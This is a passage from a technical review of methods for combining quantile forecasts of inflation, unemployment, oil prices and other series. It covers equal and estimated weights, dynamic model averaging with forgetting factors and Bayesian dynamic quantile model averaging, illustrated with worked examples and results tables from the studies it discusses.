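| Inflation, 5% quantile, 4 quarters | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| Inflation, 95% quantile, 1 quarter | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
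| Inflation, 95% quantile, 4 quarters | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Unemployment, 95% quantile, 1 quarter | 0.96 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment, 95% quantile, 4 quarters | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Growth, 5% quantile, 1 quarter | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Growth, 5% quantile, 4 quarters | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The equal-weight average was rarely the best method, but its worst result here was a loss only 2% above the benchmark's. The one-factor method ranged from 48% better than the benchmark to 42% worse. The Minnesota prior was as dependable as the average and beat the benchmark in every row. Elsewhere the average sometimes did worse. For the 90% quantile of unemployment one quarter ahead, for example, its loss was 7% above the benchmark's. Its gains for the two inflation tails four quarters ahead were not statistically significant at the 10% level.

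These results show that an average of small regressions usually beats one large regression. Carriero and colleagues did not try estimated weights, so the results are not evidence that equal weights beat them.

### Fixed and changing weights for oil prices

*Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* compares equal weights with estimated weights. Its quantile and volatility models are both vector autoregressions for the oil price, global fuel consumption and one further predictor. The forecasts run from 2008 to early 2025, at horizons of one to twelve months.

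The best fixed weight depended on the tail and the horizon. With a measure of financial uncertainty as the predictor, the best mixtures for the 90% quantile gave the quantile model a weight close to 50% at horizons beyond four months. For the 10% quantile, its best weight was 100% at most horizons.

It can be worth giving a large weight to a model that forecasts poorly on its own. With macroeconomic uncertainty as the predictor, the quantile model's loss for the 90% quantile two months ahead was 29% higher than the volatility model's. Yet a combination with 40% of the weight on the quantile model had a loss 3% lower than the volatility model's, because the two models' errors partly offset each other.

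The study also tested two kinds of changing weights. The first makes each model's weight proportional to the other model's average loss over the last 50 months. The second uses the weight that would have minimised the combination's loss over the last 75 months. The table gives losses relative to the volatility model's, averaged over the horizons.

| Weight on the quantile model | Macro uncertainty, 10% quantile | Macro uncertainty, 90% quantile | Financial uncertainty, 10% quantile | Financial uncertainty, 90% quantile |
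|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Always 50% | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Always 60% | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| From relative losses, 50 months | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Optimised, 75 months | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Weights based on relative losses gave the same average results as equal weights, to two decimals. The loss-based weights seldom move far from one half. For example, if the quantile model's recent loss is 20% lower than its rival's, its weight is 1/1.8, or 56%.

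Optimised weights changed the loss much more. Compared with equal weights, they lowered it by about 8% in the left tail but raised it by 2% to 4% in the right tail, where the study reports suspected overfitting.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Estimated weights contain errors, and those errors make the combined forecast worse. The calculation behind Lu and Su's penalty gives a rough idea of how much worse. If the forecaster picks weights for N models by minimising past quantile loss over T quarters, there are N − 1 free weights, since they add up to one. In large samples, the expected loss of the next forecast rises by about

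(N − 1)τ(1 − τ)/(2Tf).

With 80 quarters and normal errors, each free weight adds about 1% to the loss at the median and 2.8% at the 5% quantile. For ten models, the total is about 9% at the median and 25% at the 5% quantile. Requiring the weights to be non-negative reduces these increases, and the formula is only approximate when the sample contains four tail outcomes. Even so, estimating weights clearly adds more to the loss in the tails than at the median.

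Equal weights avoid this added loss, but they increase expected loss when they differ from the best weights. Suppose outcomes are standard normal and one model correctly forecasts a 5% quantile of −1.64, while a second model's forecast is 0.3 too high. The equally weighted forecast is then 0.15 too high, and its expected loss is 1.2% above the minimum. Estimating the one free weight would add about 2.8%, so equal weights are the better choice here, even though only the first model is correct.

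If the second model's forecast is a full point too high, estimated weights become the better choice. Equal weights then raise the loss by 16%, while estimating the weights raises it by only 2.8%. Estimated weights are therefore most useful when the models differ greatly in quality.

The oil-price results fit this explanation. In the left tail, the best weight was usually 100%, far from one half, and optimising the weights improved the forecasts. In the right tail, the best weight was close to one half at most horizons, so optimising the weights could do little to improve the forecasts and added estimation error.

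Differences in quality among the models may also explain why equal weights did poorly for UK growth. Phella's 57 models include some that no forecaster would choose, such as one that predicts growth from the two factors alone, without an intercept or past growth. An equal-weight average gives that model as much weight as any other. Lu and Su's methods gave most of the 57 models a weight of zero, and some of their advantage probably came from dropping the bad ones. A forecaster could get some of this benefit by leaving out the obviously poor models and weighting the rest equally.

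## Dynamic model averaging with a forgetting factor

Dynamic model averaging adds one step to Bayesian model averaging. Before each forecast, the forecaster moves the model probabilities a little closer together, so that evidence about the models loses influence as it ages. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler introduced the method in 2010 to make predictions for a mill that cold-rolls metal into thin strip, and Koop and Korobilis applied it to US inflation in 2012. Both papers forecast the mean, and other researchers have since adapted the method to quantiles.

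### The forgetting step

Suppose model k had probability πₖ after last quarter's outcome. Onorante and Raftery (2014), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, describe two calculations per period. The forecaster first raises each probability to the power α and rescales, which gives the model's weight in the coming forecast:

wₖ = πₖ^α / Σⱼ πⱼ^α.

When the outcome y arrives, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

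new πₖ = wₖfₖ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(y),

where fₖ(y) is the density that model k's forecast gave to the outcome. The exponent α is the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.95, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become weights of 0.89 and 0.11. At α = 1 the first step changes nothing and the method reduces to Bayesian model averaging, as *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) notes. At α = 0 every model would start each quarter with the same weight.

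The forgetting factor is a single number that replaces the probabilities of switching from each model to every other one. With 1,024 models, a forecaster would otherwise have to specify more than a million of these probabilities.

The effect of α is easiest to see with two models, A and B. Let the log odds be the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. The two steps together give

new log odds = α × old log odds + log(f_A(y)/f_B(y)).

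Each new quarter multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by α. An outcome from five years ago has 82% (0.99²⁰) of the newest outcome's weight when α = 0.99, and 36% when α = 0.95. With monthly data, the same α reduces the weight faster because five years is 60 periods, so at α = 0.99 the weight falls to 55% (0.99⁶⁰).

Bayesian model averaging adapts slowly in the earlier example, where model A's density at the outcome was 10% higher than B's every quarter for twenty years, and then B became better by the same margin. Forgetting shortens the delay considerably.

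| Forgetting factor | Odds on A after 20 years | Quarters until the odds are even again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 to 1 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 194 to 1 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 6.5 to 1 | 14 |

Even the mild forgetting of α = 0.99 nearly halves the delay, but the better model still takes eleven years to catch up. *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) used α = 0.99 to choose among multivariate models with and without drifting coefficients. Choosing the model anew each period tended to improve forecasts for all three countries, but the weights were so persistent that the procedure took some time to adapt to a new regime.

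A lower α is a disadvantage when one model really is better. At α = 0.95, the odds on A never exceed 6.7 to 1, however long A stays ahead by 10% a quarter. But forgetting also pulls all the weights towards equality, which may help, because equal weights perform well when the models are similar in quality.

### Results for the mean of inflation

Raftery and colleagues used one regression for each combination of predictors, with drifting coefficients and normal errors. They controlled the drift with a discount factor, so each model needed only one pass of the Kalman filter. The filter also supplied the density fₖ(y). The method has two tuning constants, one for the coefficients and one for the model probabilities. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) presents software that can use past predictive densities to update the discount factor.

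Koop and Korobilis found that the best predictors of US inflation changed considerably over time. According to Steel's survey *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), their dynamic model averaging forecast better than both the usual autoregressions and a single regression with drifting coefficients. They also tried dynamic model selection, which uses only the model with the highest weight in each period and also beat those benchmarks.

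Two models with weights of 51% and 49% contribute almost equally to an average, but selection discards the second, and a single outcome can reverse their order. Selection seems riskier in the tails because a few outcomes there determine most of the weights, as the next example shows.

### One breach and nine quiet quarters

A quantile regression produces a number rather than a density, so the forecaster must assume an error distribution to update the model probabilities. The usual choice is again the asymmetric Laplace. If two models have the same scale σ, the update changes the log odds between them by the difference in their quantile losses, divided by σ.

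In an example with τ = 0.10 and σ = 1, models A and B start with equal weights. A forecasts the 10% quantile of inflation at 1% and B forecasts it at 2%. Inflation turns out to be 0.5%, below both forecasts. The quantile losses are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for B, so A's density is e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 times B's. The model probabilities become 0.711 for A and 0.289 for B. Forgetting with α = 0.95 then moves them slightly closer to equal, giving weights of 0.702 and 0.298 for the next forecast.

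Suppose both models repeat their forecasts and inflation turns out to be 3%. B's forecast is now closer, but the losses are only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B. The log odds move towards B by 0.1, after moving towards A by 0.9 in the breach, and A's probability is still 0.680. Without forgetting, nine quarters like this one would be needed to undo the effect of a single breach.

The nine-to-one ratio comes from the penalties in the quantile loss. At the 10% quantile, the weights therefore jump in the rare bad quarters and drift slowly in the opposite direction between them. At the median, the two movements are the same size.

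Small shifts in the weights during quiet periods can add up. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and inflation stays above both forecasts for five years. At α = 0.95, the weight on B, the model that warns less about low inflation, rises to 77%. This may be the right response, since an absence of breaches is evidence for the higher forecast. But the evidence is weak, because even if B's forecast is correct, inflation has a 12% chance of staying above it for five years. If inflation then falls to 0.5%, B still has 58% of the weight. A forecaster who wants tail forecasts mainly for crises may find that the calm years before a crisis have moved the weights in the wrong direction.

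### The scale decides how much an outcome counts

The weights in the example depend on the assumption that σ = 1. With σ = 10, the breach would have moved them only to 0.52 and 0.48. For normal outcomes with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best-fitting scale at the 10% quantile is about 0.175, as in the earlier discussion of posterior intervals. The log odds would then move by 0.9/0.175 = 5.1, and A's probability would rise from one half to 0.994. At a realistic scale, one bad quarter can therefore give one of the two models nearly all the weight.

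Fixing the scale σ also makes the method depend on units. If σ is 1 and a forecaster writes 2% inflation as 0.02 instead of 2, all the losses become a hundred times smaller and hardly affect the weights.

A forecaster can avoid this by estimating σ for each model, so the scale changes with the units. The best-fitting σ is the model's average quantile loss, so a model with smaller past losses has a more concentrated density. Its weight rises more when the outcome is close to its forecast and falls more when the outcome is far away.

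If σ is fixed and common to all models, the formulas are unrounded and the starting weights are equal, the forecaster in effect weights each model by the exponential of minus its discounted past losses. This is a form of exponential weighting, and it works even if the forecaster does not believe that the asymmetric Laplace distribution is correct.

### Bayesian dynamic quantile model averaging

Bernardi and colleagues extended dynamic model averaging to quantile regressions with drifting coefficients, a method they call Bayesian dynamic quantile model averaging (BDQMA). The forecaster runs it separately at each quantile level, so a predictor can have a high probability at the 10% quantile and a low one at the 90% quantile.

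The main difficulty is computational. Raftery and colleagues could update each model with closed-form formulas because they assumed normal errors. Asymmetric Laplace errors are normal only conditional on the mixing variable zₜ, which is unobserved, so the forecaster has to simulate. Ordinary Gibbs sampling must be rerun from scratch each quarter, which is impractical for hundreds of models.

BDQMA instead uses sequential Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique from Yang and Dunson that reuses the previous quarter's draws. The forecaster runs many parallel simulations, called chains, for each model. Each chain contains one possible history of the coefficients and mixing variables, along with values of σ and the drift covariance. When a new outcome arrives, the forecaster updates each chain in two steps.

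1. The jump step extends the history by a quarter. The chain draws a mixing variable for the new quarter, then runs the Kalman filter forward once and draws the new coefficients.
2. The transition step revises the history in light of the new outcome. The chain draws σ, all the mixing variables, the path of the coefficients and the drift covariance, and repeats this for several rounds.

The jump step alone would not update the old part of each history to reflect the new outcome. One more quarter usually changes the posterior only slightly, so the chains start close to the right distribution and need few rounds of the transition step. To decide how many, the forecaster measures the correlation across chains between the first draw and later ones. A high correlation means that the chains still depend on their starting values. The forecaster adds rounds until the correlation for every unknown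 drops below a chosen limit.

Bernardi and colleagues prove a bound on the simulation error. Each new quarter adds some error because the posterior changes and the jump step is only approximate, but every later transition step shrinks that error. The bound applies to the simulated coefficients and parameters of one model, so it does not show that the forgetting factor produces good weights.

An appendix to an earlier version, *Dynamic Model Averaging for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Bernardi, Casarin and colleagues, 2016), gives the distribution from which the chains draw σ. Apart from the prior's influence, this distribution is centred roughly on the model's average quantile loss to date, so σ adjusts to the units of the data. This avoids the problem of a fixed σ.

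The transition step becomes slower as the sample grows, because each round redraws the coefficients for every past quarter. Fixed-lag smoothing redraws only the most recent coefficients, such as those for the last 20 quarters. The computing time per quarter then stops growing, but new data no longer improve the estimates of older coefficients.

### From densities to an averaged quantile

All models start with the same probability. Each quarter, the forecaster applies the forgetting step and adds a constant, 0.001 divided by the number of models, to every probability. The constant keeps every probability above zero, because a model whose probability reached zero could never recover.

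The forecaster then needs the density that each model gave to the outcome. For a given mixing variable z, the forecast of the outcome is normal with

mean λz + x′β and variance δσz + x′Px,

where β is the current coefficient estimate and P its covariance matrix. The first part of the variance comes from the error and the second from uncertainty about the coefficients. Averaging this density over the chains removes the dependence on z.

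The published equation for the density uses the inverse of this variance. This is probably a notational slip, because the Kalman filter uses the inverse to update the coefficients, and the appendix of the 2016 version gives the inverse the same symbol and calls it a variance. Anyone programming the method from the article would need to correct it. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the two parts were 0.4 and 0.05, so the variance is 0.45, but the printed formula gives 2.2. Taken literally, the formula would also give the narrowest densities to the models with the most uncertain forecasts.

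The description of the weight update also doesn't specify which draws of z to use. The average over chains equals the predictive density only if each chain draws z before using the new outcome, but the jump step draws z afterwards. Draws that already reflect the outcome would make the forecasts look better than they were, and not necessarily by the same amount for every model.

For the final forecast, the forecaster computes each model's quantile x′β, averaged over its chains, and takes the weighted average across models:

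Q(τ) = Σ wₖxₖ′βₖ.

This method averages the models' quantiles, whereas Bayesian theory implies a linear pool. Because the weights differ across quantile levels, the combined quantiles can cross.

The spread of a model's probability across the chains gives a margin of error for its weight. Bernardi and colleagues call this an approximate confidence interval, but it measures only simulation noise. With ten thousand chains, a forecaster could compute a weight to three decimals even if it is based on only a handful of tail outcomes.

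### The number of models

With J candidate predictors there are 2^J regressions, and Bernardi and colleagues say their method estimates all of them. Their inflation study has 18 predictors, which give 262,144 combinations even if every model includes the lags of inflation. Running 100 chains per model, as they did in their simulations, for 200 quarters with one round per quarter would take 5.2 billion rounds at each quantile level. At a thousandth of a second per round, one processor would need two months.

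The calculations ran on a multiprocessor cluster. Sequential simulation and fixed-lag smoothing reduce the computation each model needs, but not the number of models. The main text mentions no rule for dropping unpromising combinations and gives no value for α, saying only that forecasters typically set it close to one. Both choices could affect the results, and another researcher would need to know them to reproduce the study.

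Onorante and Raftery address this problem for mean forecasts with a method they call dynamic Occam's window. The forecaster keeps only the models whose probability is not too far below that of the best one. Each period, the forecaster adds models with one predictor more or one fewer than those kept, and drops any that do poorly. The set of models can move gradually through a space too large to search in full. For a tail quantile, though, the forecaster could drop the models that would do best in the next crisis during a long calm period, and would then have to find them again one predictor at a time.

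### Simulated breaks

Bernardi and colleagues tested the method on two artificial series of 200 observations, each with an intercept and two predictors. In the first, one slope falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.6, while the other rises along an S-shaped curve from 0.2 to 1.2. The error variance drops from 1 to 0.25 halfway through. In the second series, the intercept jumps from −2 to 2 and one slope drops from 1.6 to 0.8 at the same moment. The error volatility in this series changes from period to period.

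They estimated the 25% quantile with 100 chains, and the estimates followed both the gradual and the sudden changes. The estimated intercept also reflected the fall in error variance, as it should, because smaller errors move the lower quantile closer to the centre. In the first series, the true intercept of the 25% quantile rises from −3.17 to −2.84.

The test was easy, however. The predictors range from −100 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 58, while the errors have a standard deviation of around 1 or less. With a slope of 0.6, a typical change in a predictor moves the outcome about 35 times as much as a typical error does. No predictor of inflation is nearly this strong. Both predictors also belong in the true model throughout, so the simulations show that the chains can track coefficients but not that the weights can find the right predictors. Because the true slopes are the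 same at every quantile level, the simulations also don't test effects that exist only in a tail.

### Predictors of US inflation

In their main application, Bernardi and colleagues forecast quarterly US consumer price inflation one quarter ahead at five quantile levels, with an updated version of the data that Koop and Korobilis used. They call a predictor relevant if its inclusion probability, the total weight of all models that contain it, reaches 0.7 in at least one quarter.

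Some of the earlier examples of changing predictors came from this study, including the money supply, whose coefficient was negative. Consumer spending was relevant above the median, although an ordinary quantile regression over the full sample would have discarded it. GDP growth was relevant at the 25% quantile and the median, mostly in the middle of the sample. The three-month Treasury bill rate was relevant from the 10% quantile up to the median, and the study suggests that it took over the role of other interest-rate variables. Housing starts, private employment, the ten-year bond yield and an index of purchasing managers were never relevant at any quantile.

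Bernardi and colleagues found that the forecasts used fewer predictors in the tails than at the median, measured by the average number of predictors per model, weighted by the model probabilities. This average rose until mid-2019, declined until the end of 2022 and then rose again, while it stayed fairly stable in the corresponding method for the mean. They regard the smaller number in the tails as intuitive, but it could also reflect a lack of information, since a tail regression has fewer informative outcomes for telling useful predictors from useless ones.

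The 2016 version studied US inflation with 14 predictors and reached rather different conclusions about several of them. It counted a predictor as relevant if its inclusion probability exceeded one half, and reported results for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

| Predictor | 2016 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Relevant at the median after 1973 | Not relevant |
| Housing starts | Relevant at the median | Not relevant |
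| Private employment | Relevant at the median from the mid-1980s | Not relevant |
| GDP growth | Not relevant | Relevant at the 25% quantile and the median |
| Money supply | Relevant at the 25% and 75% quantiles | Relevant at and below the median |

The stricter cut-off in 2024 might explain why some variables disappeared, but it cannot explain why GDP growth appeared. The pattern across quantiles also changed from 2016, when the number of predictors increased from the lower quantile to the upper one. The two studies use different samples and candidate predictors, and when two predictors carry similar information, a small change in the data can shift the inclusion probability from one to the other. The forecasts may hardly change when this happens, but an economist who reads the inclusion probabilities as a list of the causes of inflation would be misled.

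### What the coverage tests establish

Bernardi and colleagues evaluated the forecasts with three tests. The table gives the p-values.

| Test | 10% quantile | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec's coverage test | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Conditional coverage test | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Dynamic quantile test | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

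None of the tests rejects the forecasts at the 5% level, and the dynamic quantile test gives no sign that past information could have predicted the breaches. Coverage was least convincing at the two outer levels, where Kupiec's test would reject at the 10% level. With 200 forecasts at τ = 0.10, 20 breaches are expected, and either about 28 or about 13 would give a p-value close to 0.07, so the table isn't enough to tell whether the forecasts understated or overstated the risk.

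The table also contains no rival forecasts or quantile losses. Uninformative forecasts can pass coverage tests, so these results do not establish that BDQMA is more accurate than a quantile regression on two lags of inflation. They also do not show how much the forgetting factor contributes. Measuring that would require running the same models with α = 1 and with equal weights, and comparing the losses. The study provides good evidence that the method is workable and that its weights change over time, but little evidence that the changing weights improve tail forecasts.

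The second application uses monthly data from 1991 to 2023 on the return of US real estate investment trusts minus that of the S&P 500. The inclusion probabilities were so noisy that Bernardi and colleagues smoothed them before interpreting them. At the 75% quantile, the probability of one predictor jumped from about 0.2 to 0.8. Such a jump may reflect a real change in the market, but one or two outcomes can also produce it, as the two-model example shows. The Treasury bill rate contributed to the 10% quantile only between late 2012 and early 2018, while recent returns on property trusts and on the stock market were useful at every quantile.

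### Climate risks and US inflation

*Climate risks and forecastability of US inflation* (Luo, Fu, Cepni and colleagues, 2024) provides the comparison with other weights that the BDQMA study lacks. It tests whether unusual weather helps to forecast monthly US inflation, using data from January 1985 to September 2022. Its method has a similar name to BDQMA but is much simpler. Luo and colleagues estimated ordinary quantile regressions on the latest 100 months, so the coefficients change only because the window moves.

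Luo and colleagues averaged seven models, all of which include past inflation and eight factors that summarise 134 economic series. One model has no weather variable, five have one each, and the last has all five: temperature, heating needs, cooling needs, precipitation and wind speed. From each weather variable, they subtracted the average of the last ten years and the usual seasonal pattern, which leaves the abnormal part.

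They combined the models in six ways, four of which bear on dynamic model averaging:

- The original method of Raftery and colleagues, with the same weights at every quantile level.
- The same recursion with a density computed from the gaps between neighbouring quantiles, also with the same weights at every level.
- The same recursion with the asymmetric Laplace density and σ = 1, which gives separate weights for each level.
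- Equal weights.

The next table shows the quantile losses for overall inflation, divided by the loss of a benchmark that uses no predictors and simply forecasts the quantile of inflation over the past window. Values below one improve on this benchmark.

| Forecast | 10% quantile, 1 month ahead | 90% quantile, 1 month | 10% quantile, 12 months | 90% quantile, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regression, no weather | 0.796 | 0.665 | 1.526 | 0.933 |
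| One regression, all weather variables | 0.835 | 0.659 | 1.572 | 1.009 |
| Original dynamic averaging | 0.770 | 0.642 | 1.484 | 0.946 |
| Density from quantile gaps | 0.770 | 0.643 | 1.554 | 0.979 |
| Asymmetric Laplace density | 0.759 | 0.641 | 1.484 | 0.936 |
| Equal weights | 0.759 | 0.641 | 1.484 | 0.936 |

Averaging lowered the one-month-ahead loss by 3% to 5% compared with the regression without weather. Equal weights did at least as well as every dynamic scheme in the table.

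The last two rows are identical, and the published scores of the two schemes differ by at most 0.0001 at all eleven quantile levels and all three horizons in the study. The likely reason is that Luo and colleagues fix the scale σ at 1, although they measure monthly inflation as a fraction, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. Suppose two models' 10% quantiles differ by 0.001, a third of a standard deviation. A month in which inflation falls below both then changes the log odds between the models by 0.0009. Even a hundred such months in a row would move equal weights only to 52% and 48%. The asymmetric Laplace weights were therefore almost equal, so the study cannot show whether such weights work at a sensible scale.

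The density from quantile gaps has a different problem, which is that it is zero outside the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile. It works like the interpolation that Mitchell and colleagues tested, but without the attached tails. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, one outcome in ten lies outside that range. The model's probability then falls to zero, and forgetting cannot restore it, because zero to the power α is still zero. If the outcome is outside every model's range, the new probabilities are undefined. The small constant in BDQMA prevents this. The formulas of Luo and colleagues have no such constant, though their calculations may well have included some safeguard.

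Luo and colleagues also report that the regression with all five weather variables tended to receive the highest weight and the one without weather variables the lowest. This is odd, because weights that reflect forecasting performance should have favoured the regression without weather variables, which had the lower loss one month ahead at ten of the eleven quantile levels.

### Component models that fail together

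Forecasts of the lower tail twelve months ahead were poor under every scheme. With equal weights, the loss at the 10% quantile was 48% higher than for the benchmark without predictors. Inflation fell below the forecast 5% quantile in 21% of months. For forecasts one month ahead, it did so in 5.4% of months, close to the intended 5%.

The component models had too little data for tail forecasts. Even the regression without weather has ten coefficients, and in 100 months only ten outcomes are expected to fall below the 10% quantile, or one per coefficient. Carriero and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 15 to 20 per coefficient. All seven models share the same eight factors and the same window, so they tend to make the same errors, and weights that sum to one cannot remove an error common to all the models.

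### A test that favours the larger model

Luo and colleagues conclude, partly from a quantile version of the Clark–West test, that combinations with weather variables consistently forecast better than the regression without them. By their count, equal weights significantly beat the regression without weather at the 5% level in 19 of 33 pairs of quantile level and horizon, and the original dynamic averaging did so in 11.

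The test does not compare the actual losses. If e₀ is the outcome minus the benchmark's forecast and e₁ the outcome minus the combination's, it averages

(τ − 1{e₀ < 0})(e₀ − e₁).

The first factor is the slope of the benchmark's loss, and the test applies it to both errors. This makes the combination look better than it was whenever the outcome falls between the two forecasts, and never makes it look worse. With τ = 0.10, a benchmark forecast of 1, a combined forecast of 2 and an outcome of 1.5, the benchmark's loss is 0.05 and the combination's is 0.45. The expression still equals 0.1, which favours the combination.

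A larger model has to estimate more coefficients, and the noise in them worsens its forecasts even when its extra predictors are useful. The Clark–West adjustment tries to remove this handicap to test whether the predictors contain information. A central bank has to forecast with the noisy coefficients, however, so the unadjusted losses matter more to it. The test and the unadjusted losses can disagree. For the 95% quantile six months ahead, the scheme based on quantile gaps has a highly significant test statistic of 3.07, although its loss is 1% higher than that of the regression without weather.

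The results for the components of inflation were less uniform. For food and beverages, equal weights gave significant results at nine of the eleven quantile levels one month ahead, eight at six months and nine at twelve. For housing, the counts were six, eleven and four. An effect of weather on food prices is more plausible, because bad weather damages harvests directly but takes longer to affect building costs and insurance.

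The journal version, *Climate Risks and Forecastability of US Inflation* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weather mainly affects food inflation at short and medium horizons and housing inflation at medium and long ones. The working paper does not show this pattern at twelve months, where food had more than twice as many significant results as housing.

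## Weights set by past forecast losses

With an asymmetric Laplace density, dynamic model averaging is a formula that turns past quantile losses into weights, and the density's scale σ determines how strongly the weights respond to those losses. Luo and colleagues got almost equal weights because they fixed σ at 1, which was far too large for their data. Researchers in machine learning and finance use nearly the same formula without Bayes' rule.

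### From Bayes' rule to exponential weights

Suppose every model's predictive density is asymmetric Laplace with the same fixed σ, and let ρₖₜ be model k's quantile loss in quarter t. The factor τ(1 − τ)/σ in the density is the same for all models, so it cancels when the forecaster rescales the probabilities and leaves exp(−ρₖₜ/σ). Bayes' rule therefore subtracts ρₖₜ/σ from the logarithm of each weight, and the forgetting step multiplies the result by α:

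log wₖ,ₜ₊₁ = α(log wₖₜ − ρₖₜ/σ) + constant.

The constant is common to all models. If the weights start out equal, repeated substitution gives

wₖ,ₜ₊₁ ∝ exp[−(αρₖₜ + α²ρₖ,ₜ₋₁ + α³ρₖ,ₜ₋₂ + …)/σ],

where ∝ means "proportional to". The weight depends only on the discounted sum of the model's past losses, divided by σ. A forecaster could compute it from a list of losses without ever having heard of the asymmetric Laplace distribution.

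### The scale as a learning rate

In machine learning, 1/σ is called the learning rate. If two models start with equal weights and their losses differ by 0.9, as in the earlier example of a breach, their new weights are 0.71 and 0.29 at σ = 1, and 0.97 and 0.03 at σ = 0.25.

The forgetting factor α sets how long a past loss affects the weights, and σ sets the size of that effect. If model A's loss is 0.02 lower than B's every quarter, the log odds on A level off at 0.02α/((1 − α)σ). With α = 0.99 and σ = 1, A's weight settles at 0.88. With α = 0.95 and σ = 0.19, it settles at the same value about five times as fast.

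Statisticians have several ways of choosing a learning rate when they estimate coefficients from a loss. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared them by how often their intervals contained the true value. A method that calibrates the intervals tended to do best, but in some examples the assumed model was too wrong for any method to work. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) applies this kind of calibration to quantile regression and searches 30 learning rates between 0.1 and 3 for one that gives 95% coverage.

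This approach does not carry over directly to model weights, because if none of the models is true, there is no true weight for an interval to cover. A practical alternative is to use the learning rate that would have given the lowest combined loss so far. Berrisch and Ziel (2021) choose their tuning constants this way in *CRPS Learning*.

### A separate scale for each model

Bernardi and colleagues estimate σ separately for each model. The log density is then −log σₖ − ρₖₜ/σₖ plus a constant, so the relative weights of two models can change even when their forecasts are the same. Suppose A's scale is 0.15 and B's is 0.20 because A has had smaller losses. If both now have a loss of zero, A's density is a third higher than B's. If both have a loss of 0.9, A's density is only 30% of B's. A breach this large therefore moves weight away from the model with the better record, although its forecast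 was no worse.

In the long run, the weights depend on the ratio of the models' average losses. Since the best-fitting σ is the average loss L, the average log density is −log L plus a constant. With forgetting, the odds on A settle near

(L_B/L_A)^(α/(1 − α)).

If B's average loss is 10% higher than A's, the odds in favor of A are about 6 to 1 at α = 0.95 and 12,500 to 1 at α = 0.99. The forecaster has no separate learning rate to moderate odds this extreme.

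With either kind of scale, the weights are not probabilities that a model is true. Bayes' rule gives such probabilities only if one of the candidate distributions generated the data, but *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) calls the asymmetric Laplace an intentionally misspecified model. The forgetting step also departs from Bayes' rule.

The same caution applies to inclusion probabilities. When Bernardi and colleagues call a predictor relevant because its inclusion probability reached 0.7, they are reporting that models with this predictor had better recent density scores than models without it. A different treatment of σ could move the probability above or below 0.7 without changing any model's quantile forecasts.

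### Loss discounting

If the weights depend on past losses, a forecaster can choose the loss. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, allow any score to replace the log density in dynamic model averaging. Using the negative of the quantile loss divided by σ as the score would give the exponential weights above. Their studies use the log score and, for currency portfolios, a measure of return relative to risk.

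Bernaciak and Griffin also avoid relying on a single forgetting factor. The forecaster computes a separate combined forecast for each of several factors, such as twelve values from 1 down to 0.001. A second layer then weights these twelve combinations by their own discounted scores, just as the first layer weights models. Combinations with short memories forecast better and gain weight after a sudden change in the economy, and those with longer memories regain it when conditions settle. The forecaster still has to choose a forgetting factor for the second layer, but Bernaciak and Griffin prove that this choice matters less as more layers are added.

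A test of the method used simulated data with 20 forecasters and a level that jumped repeatedly between −1, 0 and 1, so no forecaster was right all the time. The average log score was −4.34 for Bayesian model averaging. Dynamic model averaging improved from −0.80 at α = 1 to −0.49 at α = 0.6, and using two layers gave scores between −0.49 and −0.42 for every second-layer factor tried.

The score of −0.80 is odd, because dynamic model averaging with α = 1 should be the same as Bayesian model averaging. The difference probably arises because Bernaciak and Griffin add a constant of 10⁻²⁰ to every model's weight, which is enough to let a model recover within a reasonable time after a long period of poor forecasts. The corresponding constant in Bernardi and colleagues' method is much larger, so it may well affect their weights too.

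The best two-layer combination of 2,048 models scored 22.37 on monthly exchange rates of nine currencies against the dollar. The best version of dynamic model averaging scored 22.22, and equal weights scored 20.82. The 0.15 gain over dynamic model averaging means the forecast density at the actual outcomes was about 16% higher.

The gains nearly disappeared for US inflation, where Bernaciak and Griffin combined four models and evaluated 100 quarterly forecasts. The total log score over those 25 years was between −2.8 and −2.3 for the two-layer versions, −3.0 for equal weights and −2.5 for the best single model. Even the best two-layer version raised the density by less than 1% a quarter over equal weights. They explain that the weights sometimes concentrated on a model that then forecast badly, and that at times all four models erred in the same direction, an error that reweighting cannot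 correct.

Another way to adapt the weights is to fit them to the errors around each date. *Time-varying model averaging* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2021) does this with a local version of the leave-one-out method. It proves that in large samples the resulting weights attain the lowest possible local squared-error loss in their class, but because the loss is squared error, the result applies to forecasts of the mean.

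### Guarantees without a true model

Exponential weights also have a guarantee that does not require any model to be true. It comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice and concerns regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the standard argument in their 2006 textbook.

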